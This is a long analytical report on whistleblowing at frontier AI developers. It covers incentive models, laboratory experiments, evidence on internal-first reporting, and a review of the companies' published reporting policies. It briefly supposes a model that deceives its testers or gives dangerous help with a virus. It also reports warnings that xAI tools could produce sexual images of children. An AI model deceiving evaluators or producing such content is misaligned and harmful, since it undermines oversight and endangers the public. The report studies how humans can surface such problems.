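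If a technical expert checks the original reports and passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, 270 true and 57 false reports remain, and the probability that a report is true rises from 51% to about 83%. But the expert also rejects 30 true reports. A rejected report still has a 12% chance of being true, more than twice the 5% chance before anyone reported, so the official should give it lower priority rather than discard it.

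A second report would raise the original 51% to about 95% only if its sender had checked the matter independently. Two testers who misread the same dashboard provide little more evidence than one.

Protection can lead frightened staff to start reporting again, but it can also encourage false alarms. If it doubled both true and false reports from their level under fear, the share of true reports would stay at 35%. Officials would learn of 300 breaches instead of 150, but would have to read 870 reports instead of 435. Whether that is an improvement depends mostly on how many competent readers they have.

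### Why acting on every report can silence people

Investigating whenever someone reports, and only then, can discourage reporting, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) explain in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. In their model, a principal (such as a regulator) relies on reports from a monitor (such as an employee) to act against misconduct by an agent (such as a manager). The manager can threaten to retaliate against the employee if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator acts only on reports, any intervention reveals that the employee reported, so the manager knows when to retaliate. An employee who expects this keeps quiet, and the regulator may mistake the silence for good conduct.

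The remedy is to also inspect some companies where no one has reported, so that an inspection reveals less about whether someone did. Suppose an employee has reported at 10% of companies, and a regulator inspects 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Only about 31% of inspected companies would then have had a report. A manager who punished the most likely source after every inspection would usually punish someone who had not reported. Staff would also gain less from staying silent, because an inspector might come anyway.

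Ignoring a fifth of reports is dangerous when one of them might concern a biological weapon. A regulator could get much of the benefit by acting on every urgent report and adding random inspections. Random audits give the whistleblower plausible deniability, and *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Muço, 2019) suggests they might also encourage reports by making it more likely that someone will listen. Regulators seldom inspect frontier developers routinely, so an unexpected question about one evaluation log would cast suspicion on the few people who had read it.

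### Rewards and the risk of lies

Protection limits what a whistleblower loses, and a reward can make up for losses that no court will restore. In their survey of the research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) conclude that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but can have unwanted side effects, and that protection can encourage claims without merit.

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models a government that can either pay whistleblowers or employ more investigators. Whistleblowers suffer personal losses for reporting, and a reward may tempt people to report falsely. The best reward does not always rise with the size of those losses. A plausible reason is that a larger reward makes sense at first, but eventually the sum needed to bring honest people forward would attract so many false reports that the government would do better to hire investigators.

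Punishing people who lie can also limit false reports. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, observe that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several American reward programmes. In their model, when retaliation against whistleblowers is severe, both rewards and penalties for fraudulent reports need to be larger. Such a programme does not work if courts make too many mistakes or penalties for lying are mild. In AI cases, a judge who cannot interpret an evaluation of an AI system may mistake an honest error for a fabrication. Any penalty should therefore require proof that the person knew the claim was false. Penalising every unproven report would mostly deter careful people whose concerns are hard to prove.

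Rewards for reporting outside the company also affect internal reporting. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), the probability of an internal report rises with the external reward, peaks, and then falls to zero. This may be because a modest reward makes an employee's threat to report externally credible, which gives managers a reason to take an internal report seriously, while a very large reward means the employee would give up too much money by reporting internally.

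Managers may respond to large whistleblowing rewards by telling staff less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager who finds a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to a regulator. The manager shares the information when rewards are moderate but has reason to withhold it when they are very large. This would be especially harmful at an AI developer, where one team often needs another to fix a problem it has found.

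Rewards for AI reports would probably be too small to have this effect in California. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* recommends paying a share of the penalty, perhaps the 10% to 30% that American financial regulators pay. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the reward for one violation would be at most $300,000, well below the reported median annual pay of an Anthropic engineer. Few engineers would invent a breach for less than a year's pay, and the reward would not fully compensate most of those who lost their company shares.

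### Money, public judgment and loyalty

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested rewards for whistleblowing on 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each simulated firm had a manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the law, which enriched the whole firm but cost six other participants, who played the public, money. Employees stated in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost them 5 points, but in some sessions it also earned them 10. In some sessions the public could send whistleblowers a smiling, neutral or frowning face, and in some the public knew that the law-breaking had cost them money.

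Butler and colleagues found that rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken the motives that came from expecting to be judged. Public judgment made employees more willing to report in sessions where the public could see the harm, and less willing in sessions where it could not. The public cannot see the danger from an unreleased AI model, since nobody outside the developer has felt it. Confidential reporting to an authority may therefore bring out more warnings about such models than a system that exposes the source to public opinion.

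The experiment did not test whether rewards lead employees to lie. Employees decided only what to do if the manager had broken the law, so they could not make a false report.

Payment can also discourage honest people from reporting. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and offered payment to a randomly selected group. The offer reduced reporting among employees who had heard examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face. They apparently disliked being paid to harm a colleague. AI staff might object less to a reward that came out of a company's fine and did not depend on naming the person who had approved a launch.

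Loyalty can keep people from reporting even when no payment is involved. Butler and colleagues cite survey research by Waytz, Dungan and Young on how willingness to report relates to valuing fairness above loyalty. The choice is more complicated at an AI developer with a public safety mission, because an employee can sincerely see either silence or disclosure as loyal.

### Protecting any report or only a proven one

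Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested the concern that protecting whistleblowers encourages false reports. They recruited 648 people, almost all students at the University of Hamburg, to play a game over thirty rounds. An employer could gain 50 points by harming a third party. An employee saw whether this had happened and could report it, truthfully or not, to a prosecutor. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived, and could pay to find out the truth. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee and hire a replacement.

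Half of the employees were less productive than the replacement, so the employer wanted to dismiss them whatever they did. In one version of the game, nobody was protected from dismissal. In another, the employer could not dismiss anyone who had sent a report, even a false one.

| Outcome | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
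| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported misconduct that had not happened | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that nobody detected | 29% | 38% |

Whistleblower protection led honest employees to report more, as intended, but it increased deliberately false reports much more. Prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports, and employers did not behave better.

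The payoffs explain part of the prosecutors' caution. Compared with doing nothing, a prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one. A prosecutor who cared only about points should therefore have investigated only if the chance of misconduct was above two thirds. When an employer was reported, that chance was just above two thirds without protection and below it with protection.

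Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) argued for a stricter rule on these grounds in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, an earlier version of the study. They compared "belief-based" protection, which staff get for any plausible report, with "fact-based" protection, which they get only if an investigation confirms the misconduct. Under the fact-based rule, false reports fell to 19% among less productive employees and 5% among the others, while reports of real misconduct stayed high, at 92% and 80%. Prosecutors missed misconduct or investigated an innocent employer in 23% of cases, compared with 41% under the belief-based rule.

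The 2020 version is more cautious because of a further comparison between two variants of the game. In both, an employee got protection only if the prosecutor investigated, and in one the investigation also had to confirm the report. Requiring confirmation raised the share of true reports from 54% to 76%, but prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both variants. In the game without protection, they investigated 93%, even though reports were slightly less reliable. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underrate reports simply because the whistleblower has protection. If real officials share this bias, they could correct it by recording how many reports turn out to be true.

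The result for employers can change when every report is certain to be investigated. Hamburg students also played a similar game in which each report automatically triggered an investigation. When employees had both anonymity and protection against financial loss, managers embezzled in 8% of rounds, compared with 41% when employees had neither. Willingness to report an innocent manager rose from 13% to 54%. With both protections in place, managers trusted employees with money in only 17% of rounds, compared with 34% when employees had anonymity alone. If somebody acts on the reports, protection can therefore both deter wrongdoing and increase false reports.

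### What follows for reasonable belief

These results are weaker evidence against the reasonable-belief standard than they first appear. Employees in the Hamburg games always knew whether the employer had misbehaved, so every false report was a lie, which the standard does not protect. The first game tested a rule under which courts never catch liars, so the damage it shows is best read as an upper limit.

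The game also gave broader protection than California's section 1107.1. In the game, a weak employee who sent a report could not be dismissed at all, while section 1107.1 allows a dismissal that the company can prove it would have made anyway. An employee who is about to be dismissed for poor work therefore has much less reason to invent a danger under the California law, though the employee might still hope for a settlement.

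Fact-based protection would put the risk of uncertainty on the people least able to bear it. A tester who correctly judges that a breach is 80% likely would lose protection one time in five, despite being right to report. The proof may also be on the company's servers. Mechtenberg and colleagues tested a version of the fact-based rule in which investigations missed 30% of real misconduct. Honest reports fell only slightly, but a student dismissed by the employer lost only 40 points, worth about €2.70 if the organisers drew that round for payment. An engineer who stood to lose unvested shares could be far more cautious.

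An investigation also cannot confirm every danger. It can show that a company left six failed runs out of a safety report, but not that a model with a 2% chance of helping someone start a pandemic would have done so. A rule that protected only proven claims would do almost nothing for staff who warn of dangers that break no law, unless the law required proof only that the risk existed.

A better way to reduce false alarms is to require staff to check the evidence they can easily open, such as logs, before they report. If this requirement cut false alarms from 3% to 1% of sound decisions in the invented example of 10,000 decisions, and also discouraged a tenth of the true reports, 270 true and 95 false reports would remain. A report would then have a 74% probability of being true before any expert looked at it. Such a duty, which Lothar Gawlik failed to meet, burdens an honest employee far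 less than a duty to be right.

The stakes should also change how officials respond to doubtful reports. The prosecutors in Hamburg needed a probability above two thirds because a needless investigation lost them twice what a successful one gained them. If catching a real breach does fifty times as much good as a needless inquiry does harm, the threshold falls to about 2%. A report with a 35% chance of being true then deserves an inquiry, and so does one that has failed an expert's first check. The accused still need protection from public accusations that are so likely to be false, which is a strong reason to keep the first inquiry confidential.

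### From students to AI laboratories

Some differences suggest that AI staff would lie less than the students did. A Hamburg student faced no consequences afterwards for a false report, whereas an engineer who invented a danger could become unemployable in a field with few leading companies. Mechtenberg and colleagues accept that real employees probably make fewer false claims for such reasons. But they also ran a version in which employers no longer gained by replacing weak employees. In that version, false reports almost disappeared without protection, but with protection 61% of less productive and 48% of more productive employees were still willing to send one. Good job prospects alone may therefore not prevent false reports.

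Other differences make the real problem harder. The prosecutor in the game could pay a fixed price to learn the truth, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model deceived its testers or made an error. Anonymity is also harder to provide in a small team. If only four people saw a result, leaving the sender's name off the report does little to hide who sent it. Mechtenberg and colleagues repeat Chassang and Padró i Miquel's warning that a formal promise of anonymity may achieve little where few people know of the misconduct.

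None of these experiments tests an internal-first rule. The Hamburg employees could report only to a prosecutor, and Mechtenberg and colleagues leave the choice between internal and external reports to later research. The models of rewards address that choice, but they assume that employees compare payoffs. A tester who fears a catastrophe may care almost only about which recipient will stop it.

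## What records and surveys show about where people report

Outside these experiments, many whistleblowers tell their employer first, even where the law doesn't require it. Estimates range from half to more than nine in ten, largely because researchers and agencies counted different groups: famous whistleblowers, winners of government rewards, or employees who sued over retaliation. None of the estimates includes employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem.

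### Thirty well-known cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, examines what such an office should expect. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and one from Wikipedia, which they used only for names. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened.

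Of the 30, 15 made their first report inside the organisation and the rest went to an authority, the press or someone else outside it. By their last report, at least 25 people (83%) had gone outside. Since only 15 had started there, at least ten of those who began internally later went outside.

Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips described the same movement in 2019. They treat whistleblowing as a long process, often with several unsuccessful rounds, in which people turn to more independent recipients at each step. Beri and Baker note that this earlier research did not share their bias towards famous cases. The outward movement is therefore better supported than the even split at the start. Because of this movement, a researcher could count the same person as an internal reporter in January and an external one in June.

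Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. This is a range because 17 people certainly did, but the sources were unclear about another three. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30%, and 13% to 23% received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half and helped those of at least 17%.

At least ten of the 30 had a grudge, and at least six of these also had a moral motive. Money played a part in eight cases, but only four people had used a legal procedure that could have paid them a reward.

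In 2010, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported on 26 drug-industry whistleblowers whose fraud lawsuits entitled them to 15% to 25% of any money recovered. As Beri and Baker recount, these people still named integrity, justice and altruism as their top motives. People have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, and the study does not show that money was unimportant. Half of them also reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. All 26 had sued, so their experience can't show what happens to someone who raises a concern with a manager and gets a good answer.

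Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample has the same problem, since it includes only people whose reports had some effect and became well known. The lists are also skewed towards particular kinds of employer. Government bodies account for 43% of the cases and intelligence work for 20%, and the US National Security Agency appears three times. Someone who works with state secrets faces different choices from an engineer at a private company. Even in a random sample of 30, an even split would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

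### Insiders who won rewards

The SEC pays people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, and it does not require them to tell the company first. According to the SEC's *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2022), about 60% of that year's award recipients were current or former insiders, and more than 75% of these insiders had raised their concerns internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. The SEC (2019) reported that seven of the eight recipients in 2019 had told the company. Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends* (2015) puts the share at about 80% for 2015, again including people who knew that the company was aware.

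Others have repeated the 2021 figure in broader terms. *Call on AI Companies* applies it to all award recipients, and an article on the legal news site JD Supra applies it to all "reporters". But of every 100 recipients in 2021, only about 60 were insiders, and slightly more than 45 of those insiders met the SEC's description. Some of the 45 may have reported nothing internally. For example, an accountant who overhears the finance director order a false entry and goes straight to the SEC would still be counted, because the accountant knows that a superior is aware of it.

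Read this way, the SEC's figure is closer to Beri and Baker's. At least 27 of their 30 whistleblowers were insiders, so the 15 who began internally made up roughly 55% of insiders. The SEC's wider definition and its rewards could each explain part of the remaining gap. The SEC may increase an award if the claimant used the company's own reporting system, which gives claimants a reason both to report internally and to mention that they did. It may also cut an award for unreasonable delay, which gives them a reason not to wait a year for the company's answer. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records eight such cuts in that financial year.

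An internal report can also lead a company to go to the regulator itself. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes an award of more than $37 million to someone whose persistent internal reporting led the employer to investigate and then report its own misconduct. A researcher who recorded only that the case reached the regulator would miss that the company had acted on the internal report.

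People who win whistleblower awards are a small, unusual group and do not represent everyone who sends a tip. In the 2025 financial year, the SEC received about 27,000 tips and made awards to 48 people. These figures do not give a success rate, because most awards concern tips from earlier years. The number of tips is also a poor measure of how many people are worried. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips and over 14,000 the year before. Without theirs, the total was under 11,000 in 2024 and about 15,000 in 2025. If an AI whistleblower office published only its total number of tips, two frequent senders could make concern seem much more widespread than it is.

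The SEC's records offer weak evidence that the law affects where people report. Tips rose 18%, from 4,484 in 2017 to 5,282 in 2018, the year of the Digital Realty ruling. Earlier yearly rises had been 6% to 12%. According to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*, the SEC thought the ruling might explain part of the increase. But tips fell slightly the following year, and nobody knows how many of the new tipsters would otherwise have told only a manager.

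The SEC's 2024 and 2025 reports no longer give the share of award winners who went to their companies first, so they don't show whether that share has fallen. The "three-quarters" figure dates from 2021. In Bloomberg Law's *SEC Payouts to Whistleblowers Plummet Amid Record Surge in Tips*, the agency explains that it publishes the statistics it considers most useful and has changed them over time.

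### Nine in ten retaliation cases

Campaigners often cite a more alarming number, that over 90% of retaliation cases involve employees who had reported internally. It comes from a working paper by Stephen Kohn, an American whistleblower lawyer, and co-authors from his law firm. Whistleblower Network News' *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases* explains that they looked at retaliation cases filed over eight years under Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

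The denominator is the number of cases filed under two financial laws. It leaves out employees who reported something but never filed a case, such as one whose manager thanked her or one who accepted a quiet demotion.

Internal reporters can therefore account for most retaliation cases even if they face a lower risk than external reporters. Suppose 950 employees report internally and 50 go straight to a regulator. If 4% of the first group and 8% of the second suffer retaliation and sue, the courts will receive 38 internal cases and four external ones. Internal reporters would make up about 90% of the cases, even though external reporters faced twice the risk.

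Reporting internally could still be the riskier choice. A manager who hears a complaint in person knows whom to punish, whereas Dodd-Frank forbids the SEC to reveal information likely to identify a whistleblower. But Kohn's figure cannot show which group faces more risk, because that would require knowing how many people reported internally and how many reported externally. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* therefore goes too far when it presents the figure as a clear picture of "extreme risks". Its call for Congress to extend Dodd-Frank to internal reports is better supported, because people who go to court are the right group to count for that argument, and a law that excludes nine in ten of them has a serious gap.

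Surveys of ordinary workers come closer to measuring the risk of retaliation. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, which the CFA Institute summarises, 45% of American workers had observed wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported, 22% said they had experienced retaliation, about a third of the rate among Beri and Baker's famous cases. The survey is old, relies on workers' own accounts and probably includes many minor matters, so 22% would be a poor estimate of the risk for someone trying to stop the launch of an AI model. Even at that rate, 46% of the witnesses who stayed silent gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

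### Companies that receive more reports

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch compared how many internal reports firms received with what happened to those firms later. According to SHRM's *Whistleblowers an Early Detection System*, more internal reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years.

One explanation for the correlation between more reports and less wrongdoing is that staff who trust a reporting system use it early, while a problem is still easy to fix. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case the reports themselves may prevent little. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

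Their study improves on collections of whistleblower cases by including reports that never became public. But it does not track whether anyone fixed each reported fault. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that worry AI staff most. If a developer ignores a warning about a model it uses only internally, nobody outside may learn enough to sue.

### AI insiders

The AI-specific evidence is much thinner. The case list in AIWI's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories* names six whistleblowers and records four as having gone from internal to external channels: Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, and Shane Jones at Microsoft. It records only external channels for the other two, Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal documents, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, whose case it combines with the Right to Warn letter. It is therefore safer to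 say that four of the six tried internal channels first, although AIWI's newsletter summed up all six with the statement that "internal channels were attempted first".

Either figure would be weak evidence about frontier developers. Krupski's concern was about cars and Haugen's about social media, and some of the cases predate the current industry. AIWI also picked the six from a much longer list, so the selection reflects its choice of subject and the fame of the people involved.

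The press almost inevitably features prominently in the anonymous cases, because AIWI found them through news stories. If an engineer had sent the same warning confidentially to an attorney general, there would have been no story to find. AIWI counts sixteen anonymous cases from a single year and six named ones over nearly a decade, and treats the difference as a sign that anonymous reporting is now far more common. That may be true, but the collection includes cases that do not fit easily into a count of employees reporting on their employer. The sources in the case about Anthropic's military contract included senior Pentagon officials, and another case draws on a journalist's more than 250 interviews for a book.

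AIWI's newsletter also claims that in each anonymous case, internal channels did not exist, were inadequate or were part of the problem. Its summaries seldom include enough detail to support this. They do report that safety teams at X and xAI repeatedly warned management that the companies' AI tools could produce sexual images of children. In most of the other cases, they do not show whether anyone used an internal channel before talking to a reporter.

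AIWI has also interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers. Its *Call on AI Companies* quotes one who felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures. Another expected an official report to bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, so the interviews cannot show how common these views are. They do identify a form of retaliation that other sources would miss, because a researcher who stops being invited to important meetings may have no grounds for a legal complaint and nothing the press would publish.

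AIWI nevertheless makes a good case for expecting most AI concerns to surface internally first. Researchers and engineers discuss problems as part of their work, and a safety concern is often less clear-cut than a bribe. A tester who points out a flawed evaluation in a meeting has raised a concern internally without thinking of it as whistleblowing. Such comments would make the true share of internal reports higher than any hotline's records suggest.

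AIWI and Coventry University have developed a survey that could test this. It is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns and which channels they use. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

The survey protects respondents' privacy by not requiring them to name their employer, so AIWI has to check that they are genuine by other means, such as including industry details that an outsider would get wrong. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer than people who never had a problem, while the most frightened may not answer at all. Companies can also make such research harder. AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees about internal whistleblowing channels.

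### What this means for an internal-first rule

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing groups that entered the records for different reasons.

| Source | People counted | Internal first | How they came to be counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beri and Baker | 30 notable whistleblowers | 50% | Their reports had an effect and became well known |
| SEC, 2021 | Insiders who received awards | More than 75%, including some who only knew that a superior knew | Their information led to a large penalty |
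| Kohn and co-authors | Employees in retaliation cases | Over 90% reported internally | They went to court under one of two financial laws |
| AIWI, named cases | Six AI and technology whistleblowers | Four of six | They were publicly known and AIWI selected them |
| AIWI, anonymous cases | Sources in sixteen news stories | Mostly unknown | They spoke to the press |

These sources support the view that many insiders try the company first even when the law doesn't require it. The SEC has never required internal reporting first, yet most insiders who reported to it successfully had told the company or knew that it was aware. A strict internal-first rule would therefore mainly affect the minority who go straight outside, and whether it would be an improvement depends on why they do so. It would change little for those who feared that a manager would destroy evidence, since the usual exceptions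 ought to cover them, but it might spare some innocent colleagues an investigation if the insiders were hasty. None of the sources distinguishes between these two groups.

If people tend to report first to a manager and later to a regulator, a law should protect them at both stages. Dodd-Frank does not protect them while they have reported only internally, even though the employer by then knows who is complaining. A law that required an internal report and protected only that report would leave them unprotected when they went to the regulator.

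But the evidence cannot show how often internal reporting works. For example, two AI developers might each receive 1,000 concerns from staff. The first fixes 950, and a fifth of the 50 employees with unresolved concerns report outside the company because they trust the law to protect them. The second fixes only 300, and the other 700 employees are so frightened that only one in seventy reports outside. Each company produces ten outside reports, all from people who tried internal channels without success, so AIWI or a court would see no difference between the two companies.

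Readers could tell the two companies apart only with figures on all the concerns that staff raise. *Call on AI Companies* asks developers to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, along with retaliation complaints and the results of independent audits. This should take little extra work for large developers in California, which must already share reports from their anonymous channel with directors every quarter. A company's own count of "resolved" concerns would need checking, though, because a manager can close a complaint without fixing anything. A simple check would be to ask the person who raised the concern whether they agree that the danger has gone. If the anonymous channel allows replies, the company could ask this without learning who they are.

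## What AI companies' own reporting policies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for staff who want to raise a concern, though Anthropic's cover only one kind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, reported in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no dedicated policy by June 2026. The published rules matter most to an employee deciding whether telling the company is worthwhile at all.

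### OpenAI's policy in 2024 and 2026

In October 2024, OpenAI released a three-page reporting policy, the first from a frontier developer (OpenAI, 2024). Staff could tell a manager, human resources or the legal team, or use an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but it referred concerns about business or policy decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions. If a tester thought a launch was reckless but couldn't identify a broken rule, the concern would probably have gone to the people running the launch.

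In the January 2026 version of its reporting policy, OpenAI (2026) created a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns". It includes any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if no one has broken a rule. A report is in good faith if the person making it reasonably believes it, even if they hold a grudge. Knowingly false or misleading reports do not qualify.

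| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no rule | Goes to the team responsible for the decision | Compliance team reviews it with subject experts |
| Deadlines for misconduct reports | None | Acknowledgement within two business days (a target), update within 30 days |
| Deadlines for safety concerns | None | None |
| Reports to an authority | OpenAI does not prohibit them | OpenAI promises no retaliation and requires no notice |
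| Leaks to the press | On the list of concerns to report | Misconduct; an appendix describes narrow exceptions under EU law |
| Appeal | None | None |

When OpenAI's Compliance team reviews a safety concern, it checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation. Suppose a tester reports that a model gives dangerous help with a virus, and Compliance finds that the executive approving the launch has already read her results. Compliance could close the case without anyone reconsidering whether the executive was right. The procedure should work well when a warning in a large company has not reached its leaders, but it offers little when they know of a danger and have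 accepted it.

How OpenAI classifies a report also affects how fast the employee gets an answer. OpenAI treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its rules for managing severe risks, as a safety concern. A tester who can show that a colleague deliberately skipped a required test can expect an investigation and an update within 30 days. A tester who knows only that nobody ran the test may get neither, even though it would take an investigation to establish whether the test was skipped on purpose.

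The new rules on outside authorities are much clearer. Staff may report to one at any time. The policy's list includes the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general, but not outside evaluators.

The appendix for European staff is less reliable. It suggests that the law may protect someone who goes public after an unanswered report made "internally and/or to a competent authority". The EU Directive requires a report to an authority before going public, unless one of its exceptions applies. In a country whose law goes no further than the Directive, a researcher who followed the appendix by telling only Compliance, waiting and then calling a newspaper could lose legal protection.

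OpenAI also dropped two sentences from the 2024 text. One asked staff not to conduct their own review. Removing it is an improvement, because it was hard to reconcile with the duty to check easily available evidence, which Lothar Gawlik failed to do. The other forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. OpenAI now promises instead that it cannot access the metadata that would identify the sender, but this does not stop a manager from guessing who it was.

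The definition of retaliation is now broader and includes quietly isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who gets a bad review after raising a concern would have to argue that the review was dishonest.

### AIWI's count of eight out of thirteen

AIWI evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's best-practice principles and the EU Directive, and compared it with the company's answers to the Future of Life Institute. Contributors and reviewers included whistleblowing scholars, an employment lawyer and a former Apple employee. AIWI sent the findings to OpenAI's leadership, which replied that a revision was already under way, so it is unclear how much of the new text is due to AIWI.

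AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. This count makes the policy look somewhat better than it is, because it weights partial and significant improvements equally. AIWI describes two of the three critical improvements as partial, namely the larger role for Compliance and the new category for safety concerns. The third is the set of deadlines, which AIWI credits without mentioning that they appear only in the misconduct procedure.

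AIWI also found that OpenAI gives staff no way to appeal and does not explain how independent Compliance is of the legal team, human resources and executives. Misconduct cases raise a further problem with independence. After gathering the facts, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case, but does not describe checking whether this manager has one.

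It is also doubtful that staff could enforce the policy in court. AIWI points out that at-will contracts typically leave management with full discretion. If so, OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may add little to what the statutes already require. The company might also claim legal privilege over its lawyers' discussions of a report, which would keep that evidence from a dismissed employee.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

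In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its whistleblowing policy. The policy Anthropic published covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic handles other misconduct, including other violations of law, under policies it had not made public. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index still listed only the RSP document.

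Anthropic staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside provider. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if it concerns that officer. This arrangement favours expertise over independence, since the officer should understand a technical breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy better than most compliance lawyers. But a claim that the company has broken the policy often implicitly criticises the officer in charge of it, and an employee may not know whether to treat the report as one that concerns the officer. In doubtful cases, a director from outside the company would be a safer recipient.

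The anonymous channel may also be too narrow. In a summary updated in July 2026, Anthropic says it is specifically for reporting potential violations of RSP commitments. Staff also have an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The summary lists no RSP threshold for that risk, so an engineer who knew that someone had skipped a cyberattack test could not tell from it whether they could use the anonymous channel to report this. SB 53 requires a channel for such reports, so one presumably exists, but employees who are afraid to report should not have to work that out for themselves.

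Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has promised to check compliance with its policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI believes Anthropic is the first frontier developer to commit publicly to this. Anthropic did not specify what it would measure or whether it would publish the results.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google's code of conduct, which also covers Google DeepMind, lists people staff can take a concern to and forbids retaliation, but the more detailed policies are internal. Meta's code refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the public cannot access. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing rules for reports about catastrophic risk and breaches of its AI safety framework. All such reports would ultimately reach its Chief AI Officer, among others. An employee concerned that this officer is rushing a launch would need a way to report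 that without the report reaching the officer, and Meta's description does not mention one.

xAI had no public policy either. In answers published in 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute that its internal policy covered violations of laws and regulations, and it did not select the option for safety concerns that break no specific policy. It protected reports outside the company only if they went to a competent regulator. An xAI engineer worried about a dangerous but lawful model would have had little to rely on.

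AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign, launched in July 2025 with the support of more than 35 signatories, presses these companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out the campaign's levels of disclosure. At Level 0 a company discloses only that a policy exists, at Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how well the system works. AIWI argues convincingly that publication would not hurt a company's competitive position, since a whistleblowing policy contains procedures rather than trade secrets. Some firms in other industries go further, and a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

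Publishing a policy also helps people who are afraid to ask about it, because they can read it at home without a manager finding out. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically informed when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing.

### What the Future of Life Institute's scores measure

The institute rates each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a whistleblowing system. It took most of these features from the EU Directive, an international standard (ISO 37002) and guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce, and added several specific to AI. It relies on public documents and companies' survey answers, and gives a company zero on any feature for which it has no information.

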